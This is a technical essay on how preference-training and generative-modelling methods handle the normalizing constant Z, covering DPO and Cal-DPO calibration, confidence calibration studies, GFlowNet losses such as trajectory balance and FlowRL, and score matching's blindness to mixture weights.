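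Preference calibration can still fail for other reasons. With one label per pair, the loss pushes the predicted chance that the preferred response wins toward 100% for each training pair. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) notes that DPO doesn't distinguish near ties from clear wins. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) replaces the all-or-nothing label with a target probability σ(γm), where m is the difference in quality between the two responses and γ is a constant. The reward gap then has a finite target, γm. But calibration depends on the choice of γ, since a quality difference of 2 means a 73% chance of winning if γ = 0.5 and a 98% chance if γ = 2.

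Disagreement among people can also make the Bradley-Terry formula fail. Suppose a third of people rank three responses P, Q, R, another third Q, R, P, and the rest R, P, Q. Then P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each two times in three. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. That prediction is wrong for every pair, but it passes the binned test because the first response wins half the time when the order is random. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a related proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that if preferences depend on a context the learner can't observe, and pairs are drawn uniformly, the fitted rewards rank responses by their average chance of winning, not by their expected utility.

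### Why the loss scores the pair but not the policy

A scoring rule penalizes a forecast once the outcome is known. *A Note on Bayesian Model Selection for Discrete Data* (2017) defines a scoring rule as proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true distribution. The best-known example is the log score, which is −log of the probability the forecast assigned to the actual outcome.

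DPO's loss is the log score for one event, a person's choice between two responses. If the true chance is p and the prediction is q, the expected loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = p. For A against B, it is 0.637 at q = 2/3, 0.693 at q = 1/2 and 0.838 at q = 0.9.

The same loss isn't a strictly proper score for the policy's distribution over responses, because it stays at 0.637 whatever total probability A and B share. DPO's target distribution, the tilted distribution, isn't a forecast of an event either. It gives C a probability of 38% at β = 1 and 58% at β = 0.5, although the rewards and people's choices are the same.

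Cancelling the normalizing constant Z need not cause miscalibration, because some proper scoring rules don't depend on Z either. *Graph-based Composite Local Bregman Divergences on Discrete Sample Spaces* (2016) explains that the log score and the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, both require Z. Homogeneous scores can be computed without it because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves them unchanged. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) describes a large class of such rules for continuous outcomes. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) covers rules that use only the probabilities of an outcome and its neighbors. Under certain conditions, every proper rule of this kind is a combination of the log score and a homogeneous score.

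A simple homogeneous rule looks much like DPO. When outcome y occurs, add up this penalty over its neighbors z:

−log[ q(y) / (q(y) + q(z)) ]

The expected total penalty is lowest when q(y)/q(z) is correct for every pair of neighbors. If the graph of neighbors is connected, those ratios determine the whole distribution. For a uniform reference policy and β = 1, each penalty is DPO's loss with y as the winner. But here y is drawn from the distribution one wants to learn, and every outcome is linked to the others, whereas DPO learns from choices between preselected responses, which link only a few of the possible responses.

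### Cal-DPO's absolute targets

A single Bradley-Terry score isn't the probability that a response is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer for uses that need that probability, such as routing queries or blocking unsafe answers. But a layer that applies the same increasing function to every score can't fix the shift between prompts, so E would still score above C in the earlier example.

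Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, build absolute targets into training instead. They drop β from the implicit reward, leaving ρ(y) = log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and call it calibrated if it equals r(x,y)/β. When the true rewards are known, a squared error can enforce this. When only pairwise labels are available, they set the reward to ½ for the preferred response and −½ for the rejected one. The loss for one pair is

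L = −log σ(ρ_w − ρ_l) + (ρ_w − 1/(2β))² + (ρ_l + 1/(2β))²

The first term is DPO's loss without β. The other two pull the implicit rewards toward fixed targets, so the loss now changes if both responses become less likely by the same factor. The loss also has a finite minimum with one label per pair. With β = 0.1, the targets are 5 and −5. Reaching them would make the preferred response 148 times as likely as under the reference policy and the rejected one 1/148 as likely.

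These targets are a convention. The correct value of ρ is r/β − log Z(x). The paper's formula for the reward includes log Z(x), but its definition of calibration leaves it out. With the true rewards and β = 1, the definition would require probabilities of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.8 for A, B and C, which add up to 2.1.

Using targets of ½ and −½ doesn't solve the problem, because they average zero, while the average of ρ over the reference policy's responses is negative for any policy other than the reference. So if the pairs are sampled from the reference policy, no policy can meet the targets on all of them. A network can still come close to the targets on a limited training set by lowering the probability of other responses.

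The targets can also harm preference calibration. Suppose β = 1 and there are unlimited comparisons of A with B, but none with C. Cal-DPO's minimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.611, 0.245 and 0.144. A becomes more likely when its probability should fall to 0.476. The extra terms make the solution unique, but they also lower A's predicted chance of beating B from the correct 66.7% to 59.9%.

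The paper's guarantee applies to a version of the loss that uses true rewards and averages over all the reference policy's responses. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues state in one theorem that this loss is an upper bound on KL(π_θ ‖ π*), and they conclude that Cal-DPO converges to the same optimum as RLHF. But minimizing an upper bound doesn't necessarily minimize the quantity it bounds. In the toy case with β = 1, this loss is 0.434 at the tilted distribution and 0.380 at its minimum, where A, B and C have probabilities of 0.498, 0.184 and 0.318. The tilted distribution would minimize the loss if the rewards were first shifted to make Z(x) = 1, but finding that shift requires knowing the normalizing constant.

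The experiments are more encouraging. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback and tested it on seven benchmarks. Another method, CPO, adds a term that directly raises the preferred response's likelihood.

| Benchmark | Before preference training | DPO | CPO | Cal-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 27.64 | 26.73 | 27.04 | 28.38 |
| IFEval | 3.21 | 10.49 | 13.32 | 21.72 |
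| BBH | 41.09 | 43.27 | 42.05 | 43.55 |
| GPQA | 29.36 | 28.44 | 28.45 | 29.78 |
| MATH | 2.04 | 1.36 | 2.15 | 2.42 |
| GSM8K | 28.13 | 21.76 | 33.06 | 34.87 |
| ARC | 58.28 | 61.26 | 57.00 | 63.23 |

Nearly four fifths of Cal-DPO's total gain over DPO comes from IFEval, which tests instruction-following, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. In a summarization test with a smaller Pythia model, GPT-4 preferred Cal-DPO's summaries to the starting model's 75.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for DPO's. During training, the implicit reward of the preferred responses fell below zero with DPO but stayed positive with Cal-DPO.

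None of these scores measures reward calibration. An experiment on movie reviews had a known reward, so it could have tested whether the implicit rewards matched the known one. However, the main results give only the average reward (0.645 for Cal-DPO and 0.617 for DPO) and the fluency of the text. The gains may simply come from keeping the preferred responses likely, which doesn't require the targets to be correct.

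### Confidence before and after preference training

The usual measure of confidence calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. An ECE of 0.20 means confidence differs from accuracy by 20 percentage points on average.

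*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that, in general, base models, which are trained only to predict text, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tests, but instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse, even when accuracy improves.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why text prediction helps calibration. They prove that a model's confidence in its answers is calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on that confidence would lower its log loss. Pretraining minimizes log loss, so it should remove calibration errors that are easy to correct. To measure confidence, they sample 50 answers to each question, group those with the same meaning and take the largest group's share of the answers.

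In over 650 evaluations, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, while many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Of three versions of Mistral-7B, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base version and the one fine-tuned only on demonstrations were better calibrated. But text prediction doesn't guarantee calibration, since base models that reasoned step by step about math problems were underconfident.

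*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measured ECE on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. The table shows the three models trained with DPO. Temperature scaling flattens or sharpens all the probabilities with one adjustable number. The last column shows results after fine-tuning on correct answers to 3,000 other questions.

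| Model | ECE after DPO | With temperature scaling | After fine-tuning on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Xiao, Hou and colleagues chose these models because they were poorly calibrated, so the figures don't show how large the error usually is. They passed over the official Llama-3.1-8B partly because its calibration was decent.

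In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed Llama-3.1-8B through each stage of a publicly documented training recipe. The stages were fine-tuning on demonstrations, DPO, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker scores each answer. They asked 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as confident if its geometric mean probability per token was at least 0.95.

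| Stage | Confident and right (%) | Confident and wrong (%) | Number confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49 | 0.28 | 63 | 4.1 |
| Demonstrations | 13.25 | 1.16 | 258 | 8.1 |
| DPO | 21.29 | 2.79 | 621 | 11.6 |
| RLVR | 24.62 | 3.83 | 852 | 13.5 |

The last column, calculated from the others, is the most informative because each stage also increased the number of confident correct answers. An error rate above 5% isn't proof of overconfidence, since a three-token answer that just reaches the threshold has a total probability of 0.857. But the rate more than triples during training, while answers stay about three tokens long.

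The exact figures are doubtful. One table gives the base model an overall accuracy of 55.3%, while another gives 32.1% and 48.6% on the two sets of questions that make up the total, which is impossible if both tables use the same scoring. The base model's number of confident errors also ranges from 23 to 63 across tables.

### How much can the missing constant explain?

In that training sequence, fine-tuning on demonstrations added 195 confident errors, DPO added 363 and RLVR added 231. DPO added the most, but more than half of the increase came from the other two stages, which don't cancel the normalizing constant by comparing pairs.

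*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) is a more controlled comparison, which trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with three methods. The table gives averages over seven tests, including BoolQ, GSM8K and TriviaQA. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that maximizes reward without DPO's cancellation of the normalizing constant. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one.

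| Training | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.18 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 82.00 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.58 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.28 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO both degrade confidence, but ECE fell with both, a drop they attribute to higher accuracy. The starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment mainly shows that neither method corrected its overconfidence. DPO had a lower ECE than GRPO, although only DPO cancels the normalizing constant. But only DPO lowered AUROC, with the largest drop on GSM8K, from 0.773 to 0.629.

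Computing Z(x) exactly wouldn't prevent overconfidence either, because the exact optimum of preference training, the tilted distribution, can put nearly all the probability on one response. In the toy case with β = 0.1, it gives C a probability of 99.8%, although people prefer C to A only two times in three. Xiao, Hou and colleagues blame poor calibration on "preference collapse", in which the model favors the preferred response by more than people do. The optimum does this too, making A about 1,700 times as likely as B although people prefer A by only two to one.

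Another cause of miscalibration is that DPO keeps rewarding a larger gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, however large the gap already is. Huang, Li and colleagues tested a version that stops doing this once the gap reaches a ceiling. The ceiling is lower when the reference model is less certain. The loss still depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so Z(x) still cancels. Before training, their model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, made 1,615 confident errors. After one pass through the data, it made 1,630 with ordinary DPO and 1,591 with the ceiling. After eight passes, it made 2,409 with ordinary DPO and 1,559 with the ceiling. Much of the damage from prolonged training is therefore avoidable without restoring the constant, though ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.332 with the ceiling.

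Some tests couldn't detect a drop in the total probability of the answer options. Xiao, Hou and colleagues divide the probability of each answer letter by the combined probability of all four. If training made all four letters a thousand times less likely, the measured confidence would stay the same. Xie and colleagues similarly normalize over the allowed labels, or over "Yes" and "No" when the model judges its own answer. The overconfidence in both studies is therefore in the ratios between options, not in their total probability, which DPO's loss doesn't constrain.

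Nakkiran and colleagues' method can detect probability moving to other answers because it samples from everything the model might write. But their Mistral comparison doesn't include a version trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting point. Isolating the effect of the free total would require training the same model on the same pairs with and without a correct constraint on that total, then measuring confidence by sampling whole answers, which none of these studies did.

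## Does sampling in proportion to reward need the constant?

A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer is repetitive as well as overconfident. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are meant to preserve variety. They build objects such as graphs, molecules or texts piece by piece, and they are trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given positive weight. Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, describes them as models of distributions defined only up to a normalizing constant.

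In this literature, "reward" means the weight itself. For a language model, the usual weight is w(y) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), so sampling in proportion to reward means sampling from the tilted distribution. Here the rewards r are known, because an automatic checker or a reward model provides them, but the sum of the weights, Z(x), is as hard to compute as before.

The best-known GFlowNet loss includes log Z(x) as a learned term. If the training responses come from the current policy, a wrong value for this term only makes training noisier, but if they come from anywhere else, it changes the final policy.

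### Probability as water in pipes

Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, explain GFlowNets by comparing probability to water. Water enters at the empty text, divides at each choice of next token, and leaves at the finished responses. If the amount leaving at each response equals that response's weight, the amount entering must be Z, the sum of the weights.

With β = 1, suppose again that A and B share a first token and C has a different one. Of the 2.1 units of flow that enter, 1.3 go to the shared token and 0.8 to C. The 1.3 units then divide into 1.0 for A and 0.3 for B. A policy that samples in proportion to flow picks the shared token with probability 1.3/2.1 = 0.619 and then A with probability 1.0/1.3 = 0.769. The product is 0.476, the correct probability of A.

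The original training method, called flow matching, has a network estimate the flow through every pipe. Its loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of inflow to outflow at each junction. (Image generators also use a method called flow matching, but that one learns velocities that carry noise toward images and has little to do with this one.)

The flow through a partial text s is the total weight of all the complete texts it could become. This equals π_ref(s|x) exp(V*(s)/β), where V* is the value function from the discussion of token rewards. Learning the flows therefore means learning the value of every partial text, and information about the final reward moves back only one step at a time. Whitammer and colleagues argue that this makes learning slow when sequences are long.

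### Trajectory balance learns log Z

Their alternative, trajectory balance, checks a whole response at once. A text can be built in only one way, from left to right, which makes the formula simple. (A molecule can often be assembled in several orders, and the general loss has an extra term for that.) For one prompt, write

δ(y) = log π_θ(y) − log w(y)

The loss is

L_TB = (δ(y) + c)²

where c is a trainable number that stands for log Z. If the loss is zero for every response, then π_θ(y) = w(y)/exp(c). The policy's probabilities sum to one, so c = log Z and the policy is the tilted distribution.

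Noise-contrastive estimation also learns the constant as a free parameter, but there the parameter normalizes the model. A language model is already normalized, so here c normalizes the target instead. Whitammer and colleagues found it helpful to give c a higher learning rate than the policy. They have only one target, so their c is a single number, but a language model needs a different c for each prompt.

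Their guarantee holds only if training can sample every response. If the samples contain only A and B, the loss can be zero for any c of at least log 1.3, or 0.262. Together, A and B have all the probability at c = 0.262, 61.9% at c = 0.742, and 0.9% at c = 5. The true log Z would determine this total, but a c learned from samples of only A and B doesn't, so this loss constrains the total no more than DPO's does.

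### Two losses that leave it out

The constant also cancels if one subtracts two responses to the same prompt. da Silva, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *Embarrassingly Parallel GFlowNets*, call the result contrastive balance:

L_CB = (δ(y₁) − δ(y₂))²

Multiplied by β², this loss is the distillation loss described earlier, which fits the policy's implicit reward gaps to those of a reward model. The distillation loss came from work on DPO, while this one came from work on combining GFlowNets that different parties had trained on private data.

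The log-variance loss takes a different route. At the optimum, δ(y) is −log Z for every response, so it doesn't vary. One can therefore minimize its variance over the training samples:

L_var = E[(δ(y) − E[δ])²]

da Silva and colleagues credit this loss to Zhang, Rainone and colleagues' 2023 work on scheduling, and show that contrastive balance is twice the variance in expectation. To see why, let m be the average of δ and write δ(y₁) − δ(y₂) as (δ(y₁) − m) − (δ(y₂) − m). Squaring gives two squared deviations, each of which averages to the variance, and a cross term, which averages to zero if the two samples are independent.

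The variance is also tied to trajectory balance. For any c,

E[(δ(y) + c)²] = variance of δ + (c + E[δ])²

The second term is zero when c = −E[δ], so the log-variance loss is trajectory balance with c always set to its best value for the current policy and samples. A learned c has to be updated toward that value as the policy changes.

In da Silva and colleagues' experiments, contrastive balance converged fastest on three of five tasks, those involving collections of items, evolutionary trees and networks of causes. It roughly tied with an older loss on the other two. Trajectory balance still did worse on the collections task with other learning rates for its constant. These problems are small, with only 24,310 possible outcomes in the collections task, so the results are weak evidence about language models.

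### When a wrong constant does no harm

Suppose the training responses come from the current policy. For one response, the gradient of trajectory balance is

2(δ(y) + c) ∇log π_θ(y)

Averaging over the policy's own responses, the part that contains c is

2c Σ_y π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y) = 2c ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y) = 2c ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and c adds nothing on average. This holds even if c is wrong or random, as long as it doesn't depend on which response was drawn.

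The remaining term, 2E[δ ∇log π_θ], is twice the gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ π*). Since KL(π_θ ‖ π*) equals log Z − J/β, reducing it is the same as raising J, the average reward minus the KL penalty. With fresh samples, trajectory balance therefore moves the policy in the same average direction as ordinary KL-penalized RLHF. Da Silva and colleagues prove that the average gradient of contrastive balance is four times that of the KL divergence. The extra factor of two comes from having two responses in each pair.

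The constant does affect the noise in the gradient. In reinforcement learning terms, c is a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward to make the gradient less noisy. At the optimum, c = log Z makes the gradient zero for every response, while any other value leaves nonzero gradients that average to zero only over many samples.

Now suppose the samples come from a fixed distribution μ. The constant then contributes 2c E_μ[∇log π_θ], which generally isn't zero. No policy can bring the loss to zero, because its probabilities would have to be w(y)/exp(c), and these don't sum to one. The policy that training converges to therefore depends on μ.

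The table shows both cases for A, B and C. The second and third columns describe the gradient for A's score when the policy is still the reference policy, each response has its own score, and the samples are fresh. The last three columns give the policy that minimizes the loss when the samples always come from the reference policy.

| Value used for log Z | Average gradient, fresh samples | Standard deviation | A, fixed samples | B, fixed samples | C, fixed samples |
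|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.069 | 0.79 | 0.508 | 0.195 | 0.297 |
| 0.742 (correct) | −0.069 | 0.49 | 0.476 | 0.143 | 0.381 |
| 2 | −0.069 | 1.46 | 0.159 | 0.044 | 0.798 |

With fresh samples, using 2 instead of 0.742 leaves the average gradient unchanged, but estimating it equally precisely takes nearly nine times as many responses. With fixed samples, using 0 makes A more likely than under the reference policy, when it should become less likely.

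The error in the last row is worse. When the constant is too high, the target probabilities add up to less than one, and the model has to distribute the leftover probability among the responses. Doing so raises the loss least for the response that appears least often in the samples, so C ends up with 80%. In a language model, developers also know least about the responses that are rarest in the samples.

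Contrastive balance and the log-variance loss can't fail in this way because they contain no constant. Their minimum is the tilted distribution for any μ that gives every response nonzero probability. When samples come from an older version of the policy, another remedy is to multiply each term by the importance weight π_θ(y)/π_old(y). Unclipped weights restore the average over the current policy, and therefore the cancellation.

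### What a small loss guarantees

No real training run brings these losses to zero. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, bound how wrong the policy can be when a small loss remains. They add the KL divergences in both directions, and for trajectory balance their result is

KL(π ‖ π*) + KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ D √( K × E_μ[(δ + c)²] )

Here D is the sum of |π(y) − π*(y)| over all responses. Dividing those differences by D gives a distribution over where the two policies disagree, and K is the largest ratio of that distribution to μ. K is a coverage coefficient, but it is large only if responses on which π differs from π* are rarely sampled.

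The proof begins with the sum of the two divergences, which equals Σ (π − π*)(log π − log π*). The factor log π − log π* differs from δ + c only by a constant. Both policies sum to one, so a constant multiplied by π − π* sums to zero. c therefore drops out of the left side, and the bound holds even if c is badly wrong, though the loss on the right will then be large.

For the untrained reference policy in the toy case, with reference samples and the best c, D is 0.362, K is 2.5 and the loss is 0.235. The bound is 0.278, and the true value is 0.234. If only one sample in a thousand is C, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.615, 0.185 and 0.200 can have a loss of 0.0008, which would suggest to someone watching only the loss that training had finished, even though the sum of the divergences is 0.163. K is then 500, so the bound is large enough to cover this error.

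Hu, Chen and colleagues also prove that, under further assumptions, the bound on the sampling error falls toward a floor set by what the network can't represent. The part above the floor is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. They acknowledge that the assumptions, which include good coverage throughout training and samples that don't change too fast, still need checking for neural networks.

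### FlowRL: a small network for Z(x)

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied trajectory balance to models that reason at length about math and code. They argue that reward-maximizing methods such as GRPO and PPO (the algorithm that RLHF traditionally uses) concentrate on one kind of solution and neglect others that also work. FlowRL learns log Z(x) with a randomly initialized three-layer network that takes the language model's internal representation of the prompt as input.

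The method includes three changes to handle responses of up to 8,192 tokens. The loss divides log(π_θ/π_ref) by the response's length, because the gradients otherwise explode. It uses clipped importance weights, because each batch of responses is used for several updates. It also rescales the rewards for each prompt's responses to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiplies them by 15.

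On six math benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 35.6% with FlowRL, 32.5% with GRPO and 32.0% with PPO. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% with FlowRL, 38.3% with GRPO and 43.3% with PPO. But on the AMC 2023 competition problems, the smaller model did worse with FlowRL (54.5%) than with GRPO (64.5%). In competitive programming, another 7-billion-parameter model reached a Codeforces rating of 1549 with FlowRL, 1403 with PPO and 1314 with GRPO.

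Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the variety of solutions to problems from a hard math competition. FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, which scored highest among the other methods, though the ratings depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgment of what counts as a different approach. In one example, GRPO applied the same inequality three times and got stuck, while FlowRL tried setting two of the unknowns equal and solved the problem.

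It's unclear how much of this comes from matching a distribution through Z(x). Zhu and colleagues prove that, with fresh samples, their basic loss has the same gradient as the KL divergence from the target, and that minimizing it means maximizing reward and entropy while staying near the reference model. KL-penalized reinforcement learning does the same. A later replication lists a KL coefficient of zero for GRPO and reports GRPO scores identical to theirs. If Zhu and colleagues also left the penalty out, their comparison is partly between training with and without a pull toward the reference model.

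Removing the importance weights lowered FlowRL's average on the smaller model from 35.6% to 26.7%. Some drop is expected, because errors in Z(x) bias the gradient without the weights. But the weights also correct the rest of the gradient, so errors in Z(x) may not explain the whole drop.

Dividing by length also breaks the cancellation. If the learned constant c is too high by ε, the extra term in the average gradient is 2ε times the gradient of E[1/length] instead of zero, even with fresh samples. Training then lowers the average of 1/length, which means longer responses.

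### Random numbers in place of the learned constant

*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether FlowRL's network was learning anything useful by replacing its output with random numbers, drawn anew at each step from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 36.19% with the random numbers and 35.61% with the learned output.

The proof above predicts roughly this result. Random numbers that don't depend on the response add noise to the gradient but no bias, apart from the effects of length and clipping. The noise was also small compared with the reward term, which has a standard deviation of 15 within each group after FlowRL's rescaling. The reward term already averages zero within each group, so there was little left for a constant to correct.

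| Method | Math average, 7B (%) | Math average, 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.02 | 22.68 |
| GRPO | 32.48 | 38.34 |
| FlowRL | 35.63 | 48.39 |
| FlowRL with random numbers | 36.19 | 44.73 |
| GFlowRL | 40.92 | 50.42 |

(The table's 35.63 for FlowRL is the figure from the results table, while the text of the paper has 35.61.)

At 32 billion parameters, the random version was 3.7 points worse, so the learned constant may help somewhat in larger models. The difference may also be chance, since even for the smaller model, where the averages nearly agree, the two versions differed by 8 points on one benchmark and by 5 in the other direction on another.

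Liu and colleagues also examined the public logs of a FlowRL run. The gradient's size exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps, whereas GRPO's never passed 10. They blame the learned constant, because the policy starts from a well-trained model and needs only small changes, while the network for Z(x) starts from scratch and has a few hundred steps to learn a hard function. This explanation is plausible, and gradient sizes for the random version would have tested it directly, but the comparison covers only FlowRL, GRPO and their own method.

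A version labeled as having a constant log Z averaged only 25.34%, far below the random version. This fits the theory badly, because a fixed number should do no more harm than a random one. The paper's main text cites the same results as evidence that the log-variance loss barely helps, so it isn't clear whether this version used a constant log Z or the log-variance loss.

### An average from the batch

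GFlowRL drops the extra network and estimates log Z from the G responses that training has already drawn for the prompt:

c = (1/G) Σᵢ [ log w(yᵢ) − log π_old(yᵢ) ]

The weight w(y) equals Z π*(y), so the expected value of this average is

E[log Z + log π*(y) − log π_old(y)] = log Z − KL(π_old ‖ π*)

The estimate is therefore too low, on average, until the policy reaches the tilted distribution, where every response gives exactly log Z. For the reference policy in the toy case, the estimate averages 0.624, while log Z is 0.742. Liu and colleagues call the estimator unbiased, which is true if it is estimating the average, but not if it is estimating log Z. Averaging exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses estimates Z without this bias but has other problems.

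With fresh samples the bias is harmless, and using 0.624 instead of the correct constant slightly lowers the standard deviation of the gradient for A's score, from 0.49 to 0.48. Each response also contributes to its own baseline, which multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/G (a reduction of about 6% for groups of 16) without changing its direction.

Liu and colleagues present the method as different from the log-variance loss because they treat c as fixed when they compute the gradient. For the first update on a new group, without clipping or division by length, this doesn't change the gradient. The deviations from the group's average sum to zero, so the terms from differentiating the average cancel, leaving exactly the gradient of the group's variance. If the log-variance loss did fail in their tests, other parts of the method must explain why.

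One such part is a clip on unusually large values of δ + c. Without it, GFlowRL's average on the smaller model fell from 40.92% to 37.02%, which is 1.4 points above FlowRL and 0.8 above the random numbers. Removing the clip therefore eliminates most of the accuracy gain at that size, even though the new estimate of Z remains.

The case for the estimate is stronger on stability. Liu and colleagues report that FlowRL failed to converge on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, while GFlowRL trained both. GFlowRL averaged 78.3% on the 30-billion-parameter model and 83.4% on the 235-billion-parameter one, compared with 75.8% and 82.4% for GRPO. A language model again rated variety, this time on a five-point scale, and gave GFlowRL 3.93, FlowRL 2.64 and GRPO 1.21.

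GFlowRL doesn't sample exactly in proportion to reward either, because it keeps the division by length. Where its loss is zero, the policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp( |y| (r(y)/β − c) )

where |y| is the number of tokens. The constant c now multiplies the length, so it no longer scales every response equally. If r/β exceeds c by 0.01 for two equally good solutions, and one is 100 tokens longer, the longer one gets an extra factor of 2.7 relative to the reference policy. Liu and colleagues consider the distortion mild because lengths vary only modestly within a group.

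## What do flow and diffusion models lose?

Methods for text have to cancel, learn or estimate the normalizing constant. Image generators can differentiate it away instead, because the brightness of a pixel can change by a tiny amount. Log Z drops out of the slope of the log-probability, ∇ log p(x), which statisticians call the score function. Score matching fits this slope by minimizing the Fisher divergence:

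J = ½ E_data ‖∇ log p_data(x) − ∇ log p(x)‖²

The score function of the data is unknown, but integration by parts turns J into a constant plus an expression that needs only derivatives of the model. If the data and model distributions are smooth and positive everywhere, J is zero only when they match, so differentiating Z away loses nothing in theory. In practice, it can lose the relative weights of separate clusters, as Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020) show in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*.

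### Two clusters far apart

Suppose half the data come from a bell curve centered on −6 and half from one centered on 6, both with a width of 1. Let w(x) be the model's probability that a point at x belongs to the left cluster. If the model has the right centers and widths, its score function is

∇ log p(x) = −x + 6(1 − 2w(x))

The clusters' weights affect the score only through w(x), which is almost exactly 1 or 0 wherever there are data. At x = −1, five widths from the left center, a correct model has a score of −4.9999, and a model that gives the left cluster only 10% of the probability has a score of −4.9993. The two scores differ noticeably only near the midpoint, where they are 0 and 4.8, and about one data point in 50 million falls within 0.5 of it.

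Wenliang and Kanagawa report the resulting Fisher divergences, J. When the data are split evenly between the two clusters, J is 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ for a model with a 40:60 split and 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ for one with a 10:90 split. The KL divergence for the 10:90 model is 0.51, so the error would be easy to detect from the likelihood. Moving both clusters by 0.001 would raise J to 5 × 10⁻⁷, 13 times its value for the 10:90 model.

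This happens because slopes relate only neighboring points. To compare the heights of two clusters, we have to add up the slopes along a path between them, and here the path crosses a gap with almost no data. A comparison graph has the same problem when a single edge with almost no labels connects its two halves.

The data contain the missing information, since one can count the points in each cluster. For data with suspected disjoint clusters, *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) suggests finding the clusters, fitting a model to each, and weighting the models by their sample counts. This works if one can find the clusters, which is harder for images than for points on a line.

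### Why adding noise helps

A diffusion model learns the score function at many levels of noise. Training mixes each image x₀ with Gaussian noise ε,

x_t = √α x₀ + √(1−α) ε

and a network ε_θ learns to predict the noise by minimizing ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². The best prediction is the score function of the noisy data multiplied by −√(1−α). To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

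Noise brings the clusters together without changing their weights. In the example, the centers move to ±6√α while the widths stay at 1. The table gives the Fisher divergence between the 50:50 data and the 10:90 model.

| √α | Cluster centers | Fisher divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no noise) | ±6 | 0.000000038 |
| 0.5 | ±3 | 0.013 |
| 0.17 | ±1 | 0.17 |

The error is over four million times as visible in the last row as in the first. It would be invisible again with pure noise, so the intermediate levels matter most. A sample also settles into one cluster or the other at these levels.

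*Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why diffusion models often get the weights right. It defines a sensitivity index, the smallest possible ratio of the diffusion loss to the squared error in a cluster's weight. The squared error is then at most the loss divided by the index. If the loss is 0.0001, an index of 1 limits the error to 0.01, but an index of 0.0001 allows any weight. The paper proves a lower bound on the index for mixtures of Gaussians in any number of dimensions.

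The index depends on how heavily training and sampling use each noise level, and Dennehy and colleagues find that a poor balance can make a model overrepresent some clusters. No single noise level is enough for every dataset. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) proves, for a mixture of regressions, that the loss at any fixed level stops responding to the weights as the components move apart. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) adds that the problem may persist even when training averages over many levels, because the clusters stay disconnected at some levels.

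### Flow matching has no constant to lose

Flow matching, now common in image generators, learns velocities instead of slopes. In the simplest version, each image moves in a straight line toward a noise sample:

x_t = (1−t) x₀ + t ε

The velocity along this line is u = ε − x₀. Many lines can pass through the same point, so a network v trained to minimize ‖v(x_t, t) − u‖² learns the average velocity there, E[u | x_t]. Generation starts with noise at t = 1 and follows the learned velocities back to t = 0.

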